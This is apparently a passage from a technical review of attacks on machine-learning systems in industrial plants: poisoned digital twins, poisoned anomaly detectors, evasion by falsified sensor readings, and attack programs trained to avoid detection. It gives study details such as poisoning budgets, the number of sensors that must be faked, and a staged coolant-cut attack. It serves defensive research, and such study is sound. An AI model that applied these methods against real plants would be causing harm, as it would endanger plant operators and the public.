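Plants can also use twins to generate training data, because real failures are rare. Voas and colleagues mention this use but do not discuss it as a threat. An attacker could poison a detector through the twin without touching the historian. If k is too high, every simulated cooling failure will look milder than a real one, and the detector will learn the wrong pattern. CISA lists dependence on synthetic data among the dangers owners should protect their OT datasets from. A plant can label each synthetic record with the version of the twin that produced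 it, which makes bad records easy to withdraw. It can also test the detector on real failures, but that test can't cover failures the plant has never recorded, which are the ones it most needs to simulate.

The interface that sends commands to the plant is the most dangerous. An attacker who controls the twin gains access to its control signals and to high-level controls that are easier to understand and use. Voas and colleagues add that the attacker can meanwhile show the operator false information. If a plant needs its twin only for monitoring, a data diode removes this interface. A twin that sends commands needs a two-way connection, so the plant has to check the commands.

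### Checks on a proposed set point

Suppose the twin proposes set points for cooling-water flow, which is normally 100 litres a minute (l/min). The PLC accepts only values from 80 to 120 l/min and limits changes to 2 l/min every ten minutes. An operator then approves or rejects each proposal that is within both limits.

| Harmful proposal | Value limit | Rate limit | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from 100 to 50 l/min at once | Stops it | Not reached | Not reached |
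| Cut from 100 to 82 l/min at once | Passes | Stops it | Not reached |
| Cut from 96 to 94 l/min just before a batch that needs at least 95 | Passes | Passes | Rejects it, knowing the production schedule |
| Cut from 100 to 82 l/min in nine steps of 2 l/min, ten minutes apart | Passes | Passes | Approves every step |

The operator approves the nine small cuts in coolant flow because the attacker also controls the twin's display, which shows a steady temperature. The final flow of 82 l/min is above the lower limit of 80 l/min, but the engineers chose that limit when the cooling jacket was clean. Scale has since made the jacket 15% less effective. If cooling is roughly proportional to flow, 82 l/min now cools only as well as about 70 l/min did then (82 × 0.85).

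A limit on the total change, such as 6 l/min in four hours, would stop this attack at the fourth cut. An operator checking a thermometer that doesn't feed the twin might also stop it. Where AI changes control logic, CISA recommends using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person can step in. An operator's approval adds little protection if the only evidence comes from the twin that proposed the change. An automatic shutdown with its own temperature sensor would still be useful in case all these checks fail.

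### From simulation to production

CISA recommends testing first on dedicated test equipment and then in realistic setups outside production. This sequence can begin with low-fidelity tests, which leave out much of the plant's detail and are quick to repeat. Testers could feed the reactor's twin thousands of false temperature records in an afternoon and measure how much its proposals change. Using software versions of the controllers makes this even faster, as long as the test doesn't depend on physical effects.

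The more realistic setups use hardware in the loop, in which a real PLC controls a simulated reactor as if it were the real one. Such a test might reveal that the PLC applies the rate limit to commands from the operator's screen but not to those from the twin. A pure simulation would miss this mistake if its programmers had assumed that the limit applied to every command.

Owners should move the system into production for additional tests only after sufficient testing of this kind. CISA doesn't define "sufficient" or say how to limit the production tests. Cautious owners might let the twin make proposals for a month while operators run the reactor as before, and then let it adjust the cooling within a narrow range. They should run the attacks only on the test systems.

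CISA also warns against exposing production data in test environments, but engineers need that data to make digital twins realistic. A detailed twin on a poorly protected test server could give an intruder much of what a break-in at the plant would.

### An attack on a nuclear plant's twins

*Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023), an Idaho National Laboratory report, describes an early hardware-in-the-loop experiment. The testbed, developed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, connected a simulated pressurised-water reactor to a PLC, a training database, an attacker's computer and a control system that used machine-learning twins. One twin monitored 70 variables for malfunctions, another determined whether a steam generator was in a steady state, and a third forecast the generator's flows and levels. The researchers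 built two versions of each twin, one tuned manually and one with AutoML, which chooses and tunes a model automatically.

The assumed attacker was an insider with physical access to the control network during an outage and thorough knowledge of the system. This attacker changed one variable in the training database, the feedwater flow into the steam generator, so that it always showed its maximum value. The twins then retrained on the altered data. The table gives the forecasting twin's mean absolute error, the average size of its mistakes.

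| Version and test | Error before the attack | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Manually tuned, changing power | 0.199 | 5.017 |
| AutoML, changing power | 0.014 | 7.177 |
| AutoML, steady power | 0.017 | 3.248 |
| AutoML, its own training data | 0.012 | 0.097 |

While the reactor's power was changing, the AutoML version's error grew about 520-fold, and it overestimated total flow by 210 kg a second. The manually tuned version underestimated the flow. Spirito and Lamb report, without giving figures, that the attack had minimal effect on the malfunction detector and the steady-state classifier. Operators would therefore have received a badly wrong forecast without an alarm.

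In the last row of the table, the poisoned forecaster did far better on its training data than in service, presumably because those data contained the false values it had learned. An engineer who checked only the training error might well have approved it, but a test on records the attacker couldn't alter would have exposed the problem.

Spirito and Lamb argue that a control system acting on these forecasts could overfill the steam generator, let it run dry or cause an unnecessary shutdown. They inferred these effects because they had left out the component that would choose the control actions. They expect relief valves, water-injection systems and a second steam generator to compensate, and think the most plausible outcome is a shutdown followed by an investigation.

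They also attacked the live data and the models themselves, but give error figures only for the training-data attack. False live data rank highest in their risk ratings because the tools for such attacks are widely available. They conclude that neither way of building the twins is inherently more secure.

The attacker in this experiment was unusually well placed, and the measured attack altered only one variable. The experiment is good evidence that poisoning can ruin one twin without the twin meant to detect malfunctions raising an alarm, but it doesn't show how likely this is at a real plant.

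### Attack programs that learn

In two studies from 2025, attack programs practised on digital twins. *Digital Twin for Adaptive Adversary Emulation in IIoT Control Networks*, by Parada, Alcaraz and colleagues, examines how intruders might spread through an industrial network. Its system, HunTwin, was developed largely at the University of Málaga. HunTwin runs software copies of network devices and trains the attack programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

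The researchers first attacked individual devices with known exploits to estimate how often each type would be compromised. They put those estimates into a fast simulation, in which a team of learning attackers played matches against a team of defenders on networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 devices. They generated ten networks of each size and ran 100,000 matches on each network.

Each device's score was based on how many of the shortest routes between other devices passed through it, multiplied by a weight for its role in controlling the network. Attackers won if the devices they held accounted for more than a set share of the total score. Up to a tenth of the devices were decoys, which added nothing to the total score.

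On the smallest networks, each side won about half the matches. On the networks of 50 and 100 devices, the attackers won more often. They tended to surround the most central controlling devices instead of attacking them directly. Parada and colleagues then ran 100 matches on a twin of one 100-device network, and the attackers won 73. Chance alone could move that figure by about nine percentage points either way.

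The 73% figure doesn't estimate a real plant's risk of a successful intrusion, because the defenders followed fixed rules, the devices ran software with known vulnerabilities, and an algorithm had generated the network. The method may be more useful for comparisons. Plant engineers could run the same attackers against two proposed zone layouts and choose the one that resists them better. But the matches end when the attackers control enough devices, so they don't show what an intruder could then do to the physical process.

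Malikussaid and Sutiyo studied that later stage, with an attacker who can already change the settings of valves and pumps. Their main results come from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark. An attack program and an anomaly detector take turns to train on a twin. The attack program maximises

reward = a × disruption − b × detection score,

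where a and b are weights that balance damage against stealth. The program can see the detector's most recent anomaly score, so it can learn which actions go unnoticed. The researchers restrict it to physically realistic settings.

The detector combines three models and trains on the attacks that the attack program has found. Each training batch contains 50% normal records, 20% new attacks, 10% variations on those new attacks and 20% older attacks, so that the detector can still recognise the older ones. The attack program then trains against the improved detector, and the cycle repeats.

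| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Detection delay before | Detection delay after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth attack found by the program | 0.65 | 0.89 | Over 1,200 seconds, often missed | 210 seconds |
| Replay of old data | 0.73 | 0.93 | 450 seconds | 65 seconds |

When Malikussaid and Sutiyo kept the three models but left out the alternating training, the F1 score on the stealth attack fell back to 0.65. This suggests that the improvement came from the training and not just from combining the models.

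The stealth attack started with a slow increase in the reactor's coolant flow over 90 minutes, which the original detector treated as ordinary drift. The program then sharply changed two valve settings simultaneously. The reactor was already in an abnormal state, and the change set off a cascade of failures. As with the nine small cuts in cooling water, limits on value and rate might well have let the first stage through.

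The improvement is partly circular, because the detector faced attacks from the program it had trained against. Malikussaid and Sutiyo accept this but reply that they are testing a process for finding and fixing weaknesses, not a finished detector. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the coolant attack, which is worth knowing about however they found it, but weak grounds for using the F1 score to predict performance against other attackers. The replay result may be better evidence, since the attack program changed equipment settings and did not replay data. A more convincing test would use attacks devised by people who had no part in training the detector.

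The attack program would also be useful to a criminal. Malikussaid and Sutiyo want such programs confined to simulations that cannot connect to a live network, and the attacks the programs find treated as sensitive. A plant that adopted the method would have to add the program and its list of successful attacks to the plant's threat model.

### From the twin to the plant

Results from a twin apply to the plant only if the two behave alike. Engineers usually judge this by comparing the twin with the plant's records, but the comparison is unreliable if the records are false. Malikussaid and Sutiyo, for example, fit their twin's physical equations to historical steady-state data, then train a neural network on operating data to predict the remaining error. Poisoned historian data could corrupt both steps.

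In the earlier chemical reactor example, the cooling water is at 50 °C and the reaction gives off 1,000 kW. The true reactor temperature is 150 °C, so the true value of k is 10. If an attacker makes the thermometer read 5 °C low throughout the period covered by the engineers' data, the records show a temperature difference of 95 °C instead of 100 °C, and the engineers calculate k as 1,000 ÷ 95, or about 10.5.

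The testers check the twin at a higher output of 1,200 kW. The reactor is actually at 170 °C, the thermometer reads 165 °C and the twin predicts 164 °C. The twin passes because it agrees with the thermometer to within about 1 °C. If the testers then use the twin to confirm that an alarm sounds at 165 °C, the real alarm will sound when the reactor is at 170 °C.

Voas and colleagues suggest that a plant may benefit from several independently created twins of the same object. Comparing them could expose a programming mistake in one, but twins fitted to the same historian would share the wrong k. To find that error, the engineers need a measurement the attacker couldn't reach, such as a hand-held thermometer reading. Voas and colleagues also mention the option of declaring a twin untestable and treating it as the standard of correctness. A plant that did this would be very unlikely to discover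 the poisoning.

Testers also can't use a twin to study effects that it leaves out. Spirito and Lamb trained their twins on seven hours of simulated operation at the beginning of a reactor's life, so the training data didn't cover worn equipment. Malikussaid and Sutiyo warn that inaccuracies in a simulated process could lead their attack program to exploits that wouldn't work in reality. A twin can also hide a real weakness, which is more dangerous. An attack that relies on scale in the cooling jacket will do no harm on a twin whose jacket is always clean, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the plant is safe.

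Engineers may insert software probes into a twin to record its internal state, but the probes can distort the test. Voas and colleagues note that they can slow the twin down and put it out of sync with the real object. They suggest using the probes only to collect raw data and analysing it elsewhere.

A small, harmless change in production gives some evidence of whether a twin is accurate enough. Suppose the twin predicts that cutting the cooling water from 100 to 98 l/min will warm the reactor by 2 °C, but an independent thermometer shows a rise of 4 °C. The twin doesn't model the cooling accurately, and the testers should correct it and repeat any attack tests that depend on cooling. If the figures match, the twin is probably reliable near 100 l/min. The testers still wouldn't know how well it predicts the reactor's behaviour at 82 l/min, which they couldn't safely test on the real reactor.

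## Laboratory studies of poisoned training data in industrial anomaly detectors

Spirito and Lamb poisoned a forecasting digital twin by changing one variable in its training database. Other researchers have tried poisoning the training data of anomaly detectors, which are attractive targets because plants rely on them to detect intruders.

Because these detectors usually learn only from records that someone believes to be normal, they treat anything in the training set as normal.

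### Two routes into the training set

Some plants train their detectors online, regularly updating them with readings from the running process. An attacker who controls a sensor can then send false readings that gradually approach the values planned for the real attack, as the slowly drifting temperatures that misled the reactor's digital twin did. Anomaly detectors are usually harder to mislead because they compare related measurements, such as a tank level with flows, valves and pumps.

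Other plants train their detectors offline on archived data. An attacker can insert records of an attack into the archive as normal operation, and one batch may be enough. Attack records can also enter the training data as normal operation by accident. Ozbek and colleagues mention missing labels, wrong start or end times for attack periods, and careless merging of exports.

Online poisoning is slower because the false readings have to get past the detector. A sensible operator won't retrain on data that set off an alarm. Unlike contaminated archive data, the false readings also reach the PLC, which acts on them, so the poisoning may disturb the process long before the planned attack.

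The rule against retraining on data that sets off alarms can also exclude legitimate data, which sometimes changes a lot. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) left SWaT's chemical analysers out of detector training because their baselines had shifted by 18 standard deviations between records. Such readings would set off alarms and never enter the training set, so an engineer would eventually have to override the rule, and would need to be sure that the shift was genuine.

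### Online poisoning, 2020 to 2022

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studies online poisoning of an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of readings and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the residual, the gap between the real and reconstructed values, exceeds a threshold. The paper mostly uses a threshold of 0.2, on a scale where each sensor's readings in training ran from 0 to 1.

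The assumed attacker controls one sensor but can't get into the plant network, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false value. But the attacker knows the model's weights and retraining schedule in full. The attacker wants the retrained detector to miss one particular attack without raising false alarms, since a burst of them would reveal the poisoning.

Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms to find false readings that could serve as poison. The interpolation algorithm tries values between the current poison and the planned attack, and takes smaller steps whenever the detector raises an alarm. The back-gradient algorithm works backwards through the training process to calculate how a change in the poison would affect the model's error on the planned attack. On artificial signals, the back-gradient algorithm could hide larger attacks, but each round took about 67 seconds, compared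 with just over one second for interpolation.

They then tried to hide ten of the recorded SWaT attacks, but neither algorithm could hide any of them at full strength. Most of these attacks pushed a reading far beyond anything in the training data. In one, a tank level reached 1.814 on a scale where the training maximum was 1.

Weaker versions of four attacks evaded detection. One needed no poisoning because its residual was already below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. Kravchik and Shabtai stopped the other three by adding two related signals to each model. They concluded that detectors based on the physics of a process "cannot easily be manipulated".

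Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) soon contradicted this conclusion in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. They kept the same attacker and algorithms but used seven SWaT attacks, all of which falsified water levels. They tested each attack on autoencoders that processed windows of 2, 10, 20 or 30 consecutive readings. Interpolation hid the attack in 25 of the 28 combinations, and back-gradient did so in 20.

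Kravchik and colleagues did not test which change in the set-up caused the different result, but the size of the attacks is a good candidate. The SWaT recording contains only the false readings during the attacks, and they also wanted to know what the sensors would have shown without them. They therefore rebuilt the attacks on clean training data, where none of them moved a reading by more than the full width of its normal range. An autoencoder is probably much easier to retrain on such values than on the extreme ones in the original recording.

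However, the extra signals no longer helped in 2021. For two of the attacks on the raw-water tank, the detectors monitored the same level, flow, valve and pump signals that had blocked poisoning in 2020. The resilience that Kravchik and Shabtai found therefore seems to have depended on the particular attacks and set-up. A real attacker can choose a milder attack that still overflows a tank.

Each poisoning sample was a stretch of false readings long enough to cover at least one full cycle of the signal. Hiding one attack by interpolation took one sample when the window was two readings long, but 32 samples when it was 30 readings long. In many tests on artificial signals, the attacker needed several times as much poisoned data as there was original training data. A test counted as a failure if the algorithm had not succeeded after 300 rounds. Kravchik and colleagues say that with unlimited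 time, the algorithm could get the detector to accept any attack that the network could reproduce. They had limited the network's output to twice the width of the normal range, which restricted the attacks it could reproduce.

They also tried three defences.

| Defence | Effect on the attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 | More poison needed; one gradual attack, easy to hide before, now succeeded only with the shortest window | No false alarms on SWaT even at 0.05 |
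| Use longer windows | Usually more poison needed | F1 on SWaT fell from 0.846 with single readings to 0.824 with windows of 40 |
| Run two detectors, with windows of 2 and 22 | On artificial signals, 62 samples needed to hide a large attack, compared with 8 and 5 for the detectors on their own | A second model to run and maintain |

The two-detector result looks the most useful, although using two detectors did not stop the attack. If each sample needed its own weekly retraining, 62 samples would take more than a year, and ordinary drift might well undo the attacker's work in that time. The threshold result may be optimistic for a real plant, which could have more noise and drift than the SWaT recording.

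### When the process reacts

All these tests used recorded data, so an attacker could change one column of numbers without affecting the others. In a running plant, a false level reading makes the controller open or close a valve. This changes the flow and, in turn, other levels, and all of these changes appear in the detector's input.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) therefore moved to the Tennessee Eastman chemical plant simulator, which Malikussaid and Sutiyo later used, in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*. They designed four attacks in which false readings from one sensor eventually force the plant to shut down. This was difficult because the simulator's 20 controllers corrected small disturbances, while large ones tripped the safety limits immediately. The same false reading might cause a shutdown at one moment and do nothing a few hours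 later. The poisoned data could also shut the plant down too early and expose the attacker.

The researchers solved this by training two extra models. One predicted how the other signals would respond to the poison, and the other estimated whether a disturbance would cause a shutdown. The attack went ahead only if the estimated probability of a shutdown was above 0.8. They used interpolation because the back-gradient method was too unpredictable here.

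| Attack | Poisoning samples | Alarms without poisoning | Alarms with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| False increase in the feed of one reactant | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| False increase in the separator's outflow | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| False decrease in the separator's outflow | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| Separator outflow stuck at one value | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The 71 remaining alarms came just before the shutdown, too late to be of use to an operator.

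This is the best evidence that online poisoning can work on a process that responds. But the attacker had a perfect copy of the plant to practise on. For one of the four attacks, the data for the shutdown model included 19,537 simulated cases, and nobody could run that many trials on a working chemical plant without being noticed. Someone who had stolen the plant's digital twin might be able to run them on that. Kravchik and colleagues conclude that attacks perform differently on static data and on a dynamic process, and that researchers should test them on a dynamic process.

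The static tests were also repeated on two other water datasets, BATADAL (a simulated distribution network) and WADI (a small physical one). Both algorithms succeeded at most window lengths, except that with a window of 30, back-gradient failed on BATADAL and interpolation failed on WADI. An attacker would therefore want both.

The 2022 study tested how much an attacker needs to know about the detector by preparing poison against one detector and using it on another, with artificial signals. When the two differed only in their optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, the poison often still worked. The published results list 16 successful poisonings, of which 13 carried over to the Momentum optimiser and nine to Adam. (The study's text gives 32 successes, which would make the rates 40% and 28%, but the results cover only 30 combinations.) When the defender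 used a convolutional network instead of an autoencoder, the poison failed in all 70 tests. However, it lowered that network's residual by a similar amount, so a more persistent attacker might have succeeded. Keeping the detector's design secret seems to give some protection, but not enough for a plant to rely on.

Ndiaye and colleagues gradually poisoned a water simulator's fault detector. They targeted particular input variables and measured the impact with explainability metrics, which estimate how much each input contributes to a model's output. Their proof of concept shows that gradual poisoning can be used against fault detectors as well as intrusion detectors. A fault detector that had slowly learned to accept a failing pump would be just as useful to a saboteur as a poisoned intrusion detector.

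### Eleven detectors and a contaminated archive

In August 2026 Ozbek and colleagues published a broad test of the offline route, using SWaT. Their attacker can alter only the training data. The attacker knows which variables the detectors use and roughly how engineers build those detectors, but doesn't calculate an optimal poison.

They tested three kinds of contamination:

- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack readings to the training set as if they were normal.
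- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings closest to the average normal reading.
- Feature noise adds no readings, but makes small random changes to some of the normal ones.

Each had four budgets, from 1% to 10% of the clean training set. With 11 detectors and three random seeds, which varied the data split and the choice of readings, there were 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean runs for comparison.

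A poisoning budget of 1% is small. Ten of the detectors were trained on 70% of 395,298 normal readings, or about 276,700. At one reading a second, that is 77 hours of operation, of which 1% is 46 minutes.

| Budget | Attack readings injected | As recording time | Share of the final training set | Share of the attack readings available to inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,767 | 46 minutes | 1.0% | 7% |
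| 3% | 8,301 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 2.9% | 22% |
| 5% | 13,835 | 3 hours 51 minutes | 4.8% | 36% |
| 10% | 27,670 | 7 hours 41 minutes | 9.1% | 72% |

At 1% random injection, F1 scores fell for four of the five best detectors on clean data: LOF from 0.876 to 0.398, KNN from 0.848 to 0.335, ABOD from 0.874 to 0.305 and LSTM-AE from 0.881 to 0.440.

The next table gives the worst result for each detector across all 12 combinations of method and budget. The lowest F1 is the clean score minus the worst drop.

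| Detector | What makes a reading suspicious | Clean F1 | Attack readings missed when clean | Worst drop in F1 | Lowest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-AE | A neural network reconstructs its 30-reading window badly | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 | 0.44 |
| LOF (local outlier factor) | Its surroundings are emptier than those of its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 | 0.22 |
| ABOD (angle-based detection) | Its neighbours all lie in much the same direction | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 | 0.20 |
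| AE (autoencoder) | A neural network reconstructs the single reading badly | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 | 0.57 |
| KNN (nearest neighbours) | The fifth-nearest training reading is far away | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 | 0.20 |
| SVM (support vector machine) | It lies outside a boundary around the training data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 | 0.75 |
| PCA (principal component analysis) | It doesn't follow the main patterns in which the variables move together | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 | 0.77 |
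| HBOS (histograms) | Its values are rare, one variable at a time | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 | 0.76 |
| CBLOF (clusters) | It is far from the large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 | 0.57 |
| Isolation forest | A few random cuts separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 | 0.73 |
| MCD (robust covariance) | It is far from a centre calculated without the most extreme readings | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 | 0.60 |

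A detector that raised an alarm for every reading would score 0.22 on this data, because 12.14% of the readings are attacks. LOF, ABOD and KNN did no better in their worst conditions.

### Why neighbours fail and averages hold

The difference comes mostly from how each detector scores a reading. In one SWaT attack, a level sensor reported 1,100 mm for seven minutes, leaving about 420 records. A 1% poisoning budget covers roughly one in 20 attack readings across the whole recording, so about 21 of the 420 would enter the training set as normal.

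KNN scores a reading only by its distance to the fifth-nearest training reading. Before the contamination, a new reading from this attack would have been far from everything in the training set. The contaminated set contains 21 near copies of it, so the fifth-nearest reading is very close and the score looks normal, even though the other 276,700 readings are nothing like it.

LOF fails in a related way. It compares the density of readings around a given reading with the density around its neighbours. When most of an attack reading's neighbours are also attack readings, they are all about equally isolated, so none stands out. ABOD's performance drops because an injected group can surround the new reading.

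HBOS divides each variable's range into ten bins and counts how many training readings fall into each. Adding 21 readings at 1,100 mm, or even a few thousand, leaves their bin nearly empty compared with the bins for ordinary levels, so a reading of 1,100 mm still looks rare. PCA uses patterns across the whole training set, which hardly change when 1% of the readings are odd.

Isolation forest builds each of its 100 trees from only 256 readings. At the 1% budget, a typical tree contains two or three attack readings, which a few random cuts can still separate from the rest. Even at 10% it contains only about 23. The SVM's settings let about 1% of the training readings fall outside its boundary, which may be why a small number of injected readings didn't stretch it much.

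The autoencoder falls in between. It has to fit all its training data, so it reconstructs attack readings better as their share grows, and its score declined gradually to about 0.57 at 10% random injection. For LSTM-AE, which works on sequences, nearly all of the decline occurred by 1%. That result is hard to interpret because Ozbek and colleagues drew individual attack readings at random, appended them to the normal recording and then cut the combined data into windows of 30. The contaminated windows may therefore have mixed moments from different attacks, which would not happen in a real archive with a mislabelled attack.

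At low budgets, similarity-targeted injection was usually less harmful than random injection, probably because it picks the attack readings that look most normal, so the others stay as far from the training data as before. At a 10% budget, it injects 72% of the available attack readings, so its selection overlaps heavily with a random one, and LOF, KNN and ABOD fail there too.

Feature noise had very little effect, but its typical size was only 15% of each variable's standard deviation, and it wasn't biased in any direction. Ozbek and colleagues say that this result doesn't show robustness to biased or coordinated changes, which someone with access to a data historian would presumably make.

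### The 50,000-reading subsamples

Ozbek and colleagues fitted KNN, LOF, ABOD, SVM and MCD on a random subsample of 50,000 training readings because these methods would have been slow on the full set. They don't say whether they injected the attack readings before or after drawing the subsample, which affects what "1%" means.

| Order of steps at the 1% budget | Attack readings in the fitted data | Share |
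|---|---|---|
| Inject 2,767, then draw 50,000 | About 495 | 1.0% |
| Draw 50,000, then inject 1% of that | 500 | 1.0% |
| Draw 50,000, then inject 2,767 | 2,767 | 5.2% |

In the last case, the detectors that failed would have been exposed to five times the contamination that isolation forest or PCA was, so the comparison would be biased against them. That couldn't explain the whole difference, because the SVM also used a subsample and lost only 0.068 in its worst condition.

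In the other two cases, about 500 readings were enough to ruin three good detectors. But only about four of the 420 records from the seven-minute attack would then be in the fitted data, fewer than the five that KNN needs, so it is unclear why KNN still failed.

This may be because one attack accounts for most of the attack data. The SWaT attacks are supposed to last up to an hour, but *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* notes that the labels include a ten-hour disruption of the filtration stage. That is about 36,000 readings, or two-thirds of all the attack readings in the set. About 330 of the 500 injected readings would come from this disruption, and if the plant stayed in a similar state throughout, KNN would have many close neighbours for most of the attack readings in the test.

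A detector that caught only the ten-hour disruption would have a recall of about 0.66. On clean data, recall was 0.69 for PCA, 0.66 for HBOS and 0.58 for isolation forest. The published scores aren't broken down by attack, so the stable detectors may be stable mainly because they keep catching one long, obvious event while missing many of the short ones. A score that counted whole attacks instead of seconds would settle this.

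### How far to trust the ranking

The comparison rests on one plant, and the data may come from an even narrower slice of its history than it seems. Ozbek and colleagues say that their pool of 449,919 readings combines the normal and attack files. *SRLR* (2025), a paper on recovering control logic from plant data, gives exactly this number of readings, with the same 12.14% of attacks, for the attack period alone. If the pool is really just those four days, ten of the 11 detectors learned "normal" from the gaps between attacks, when the plant may still have been recovering. (LSTM-AE trained on the separate recording of normal operation.)

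The random split also helped those ten detectors on clean data. It could put one second of operation in the training set and the next in the test set, so a normal test reading nearly always had a similar reading in the training set. KNN and LOF benefit most from this, so their clean scores are probably too high. They may lead PCA by less in a plant, where the test data always come later than the training data.

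After each contamination, Ozbek and colleagues chose a new alarm threshold using clean, labelled validation data. Few plants have labelled attacks on their own process, and those that do would probably take them from the same archive as the training data, with the same mistakes. Engineers might then choose a bad threshold and still see a good score. Ozbek and colleagues accept that it may be optimistic to assume clean, labelled data are available.

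Tuning was also uneven. The team searched 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of LSTM-AE, while most of the other models ran on default or near-default settings. The team also selected the final neural networks partly for their resistance to similarity-targeted injection at 10%. These choices gave the neural networks an advantage in robustness, but they were still less robust than PCA and the SVM, which makes this finding somewhat stronger.

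Ozbek and colleagues recommend PCA and the SVM as the best balance of accuracy, robustness and computing time (PCA trained in 1.5 seconds, KNN in 264). This is reasonable for a plant that can't be sure its archived data is clean. If the data is known to be clean, there is good reason to prefer LOF, which missed less than half as many attack readings as PCA on clean data. A plant could also run both and investigate if LOF stopped flagging events that PCA still flagged. The study did not test this combination, but it resembles the pair of detectors that slowed the online attacker.

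PCA's good result is also limited because the experiment included no attacks designed specifically against PCA. *ANTIDOTE*, a 2009 study by Rubinstein and colleagues that Ozbek and colleagues cite, found that poisoning could distort PCA-based detectors by shifting what they had learned as normal. An attacker who knows that a plant uses PCA can look for data that shift the main patterns it learns in the attacker's favour, and 1% of well-chosen readings may do more damage than 10% of random ones.

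*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (2026) describes an attacker of this more capable kind, whose target is a controller that engineers design from recorded data. A detector screens the data using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a reading is from the average, given how much each variable normally varies and how the variables move together.

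Many different readings have the same distance. If two unrelated variables each have a standard deviation of 1, a reading that is 3 above average on the first and exactly average on the second scores 3, and so does one with the values swapped. The attacker uses this to alter the data in ways that harm the controller without changing any anomaly score. The attacker has to know the true model of the system and control the sensor channel while the engineers collect the data, which are demanding requirements. But the attacker can work out the transformation in advance and apply it to each new reading as it arrives, and engineers who screened the training data by this score alone would accept all the altered readings.

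## Laboratory studies of manipulated inputs and altered models

An attacker who can't reach the training data may still be able to change the live readings a model receives (evasion) or the finished model itself. Most of the industrial experiments concern evasion.

### Why readings are harder to fake than images

Much of the research on evasion began with images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly without a viewer noticing. In a plant, a false reading can be far from the true one, but it has to agree with the other readings.

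Suppose a tank with a floor area of 2 m² gains a net 1 m³ of water an hour, so its level rises by 0.5 m an hour. An intruder who wants it to overflow unnoticed freezes the level reading at 0.8 m. After an hour, the level calculated from the flow meters is 1.3 m, and a detector that monitors both the level and flow readings will raise an alarm. The intruder could falsify a flow meter too, but the false reading would have to agree with the state of the pump and the level in the next tank.

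Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* that devices in an industrial control system may be kilometres apart, so an attacker may control only some of them. The attacker also has to calculate each false value before the next reading is due.

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, examined another difficulty, which attackers face when a detector predicts the next reading from earlier ones. A false reading changes the detector's next prediction, so each time the attacker adjusts the false sequence, the values it has to match also change. Some adjustments that should have reduced the detector's error increased it.

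### Early experiments

Erba and colleagues attacked an autoencoder-based detector using the BATADAL (43 variables) and WADI (82 sensors) water datasets. Their attacker was positioned between the PLCs and the SCADA system, and so could deceive the detector without disturbing the controllers.

The researchers tried two tailored attacks. The white-box attacker searched for values that lowered the detector's error. The black-box attacker, who knew only that the plant used deep learning, recorded normal traffic and trained a separate network to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. For comparison, they also replayed recordings from earlier days. The table gives the detector's recall.

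| Attacker's access | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors, replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, white-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One PLC's sensors, replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One PLC's sensors, white-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One PLC's sensors, black-box, reading all traffic | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| One PLC's sensors, black-box, reading only those sensors | 0.39 | 0.45 |

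Falsifying just four of WADI's 82 sensors was enough for the white-box attacker to cut recall to 0.12.

Replay works well if the attacker controls every sensor, because the recorded readings are consistent with each other. If some sensors still send live readings, those may contradict the recording. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the variables. This conclusion is too general, because replaying one PLC's sensors on BATADAL cut recall to 0.36, almost as low as the tailored attacks did.

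They also ran the detector on the live WADI testbed and disturbed the process five times, for between one and 22 minutes each. The detector caught four of the disturbances when they were not concealed and none when either tailored attack concealed them. The black-box calculation took about 5 ms, well within the ten seconds between readings. The trial simulated the falsified readings and assumed the attacker controlled all the sensors, so it is weaker evidence about an intruder who controls only a few.

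Zizzo and colleagues used SWaT to test a detector that predicted each reading from earlier ones. They assumed an attacker who knew the detector fully and could predict everything about the process except sensor noise. When the detector monitored only 12 flow and level sensors, it caught 24 of 34 attacks, and they hid 23 of those 24 by falsifying an average of 2.87 sensors. When it also monitored pumps and valves, it caught 29 attacks, and they hid 27 of those by falsifying an average of 3.74 of the 26 signals.

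The number of sensors that had to be falsified varied widely around these averages. With the 12 sensors, stopping the alarms took an average of 1.4 false sensors for attacks that set off fewer than six, and 5.63 for attacks that set off six or more. In one case, an attack meant to drain a tank set off alarms on four sensors, and falsifying a single level sensor stopped all four alarms.

Small differences between detectors also affected whether attacks stayed hidden. Zizzo and colleagues trained a second detector with the same design and data, then tested it on the false readings they had prepared for the first. With the 12 sensors, 18 of the 23 attacks that the first detector missed also got past the second, but with all 26 signals only 15 of 27 did.

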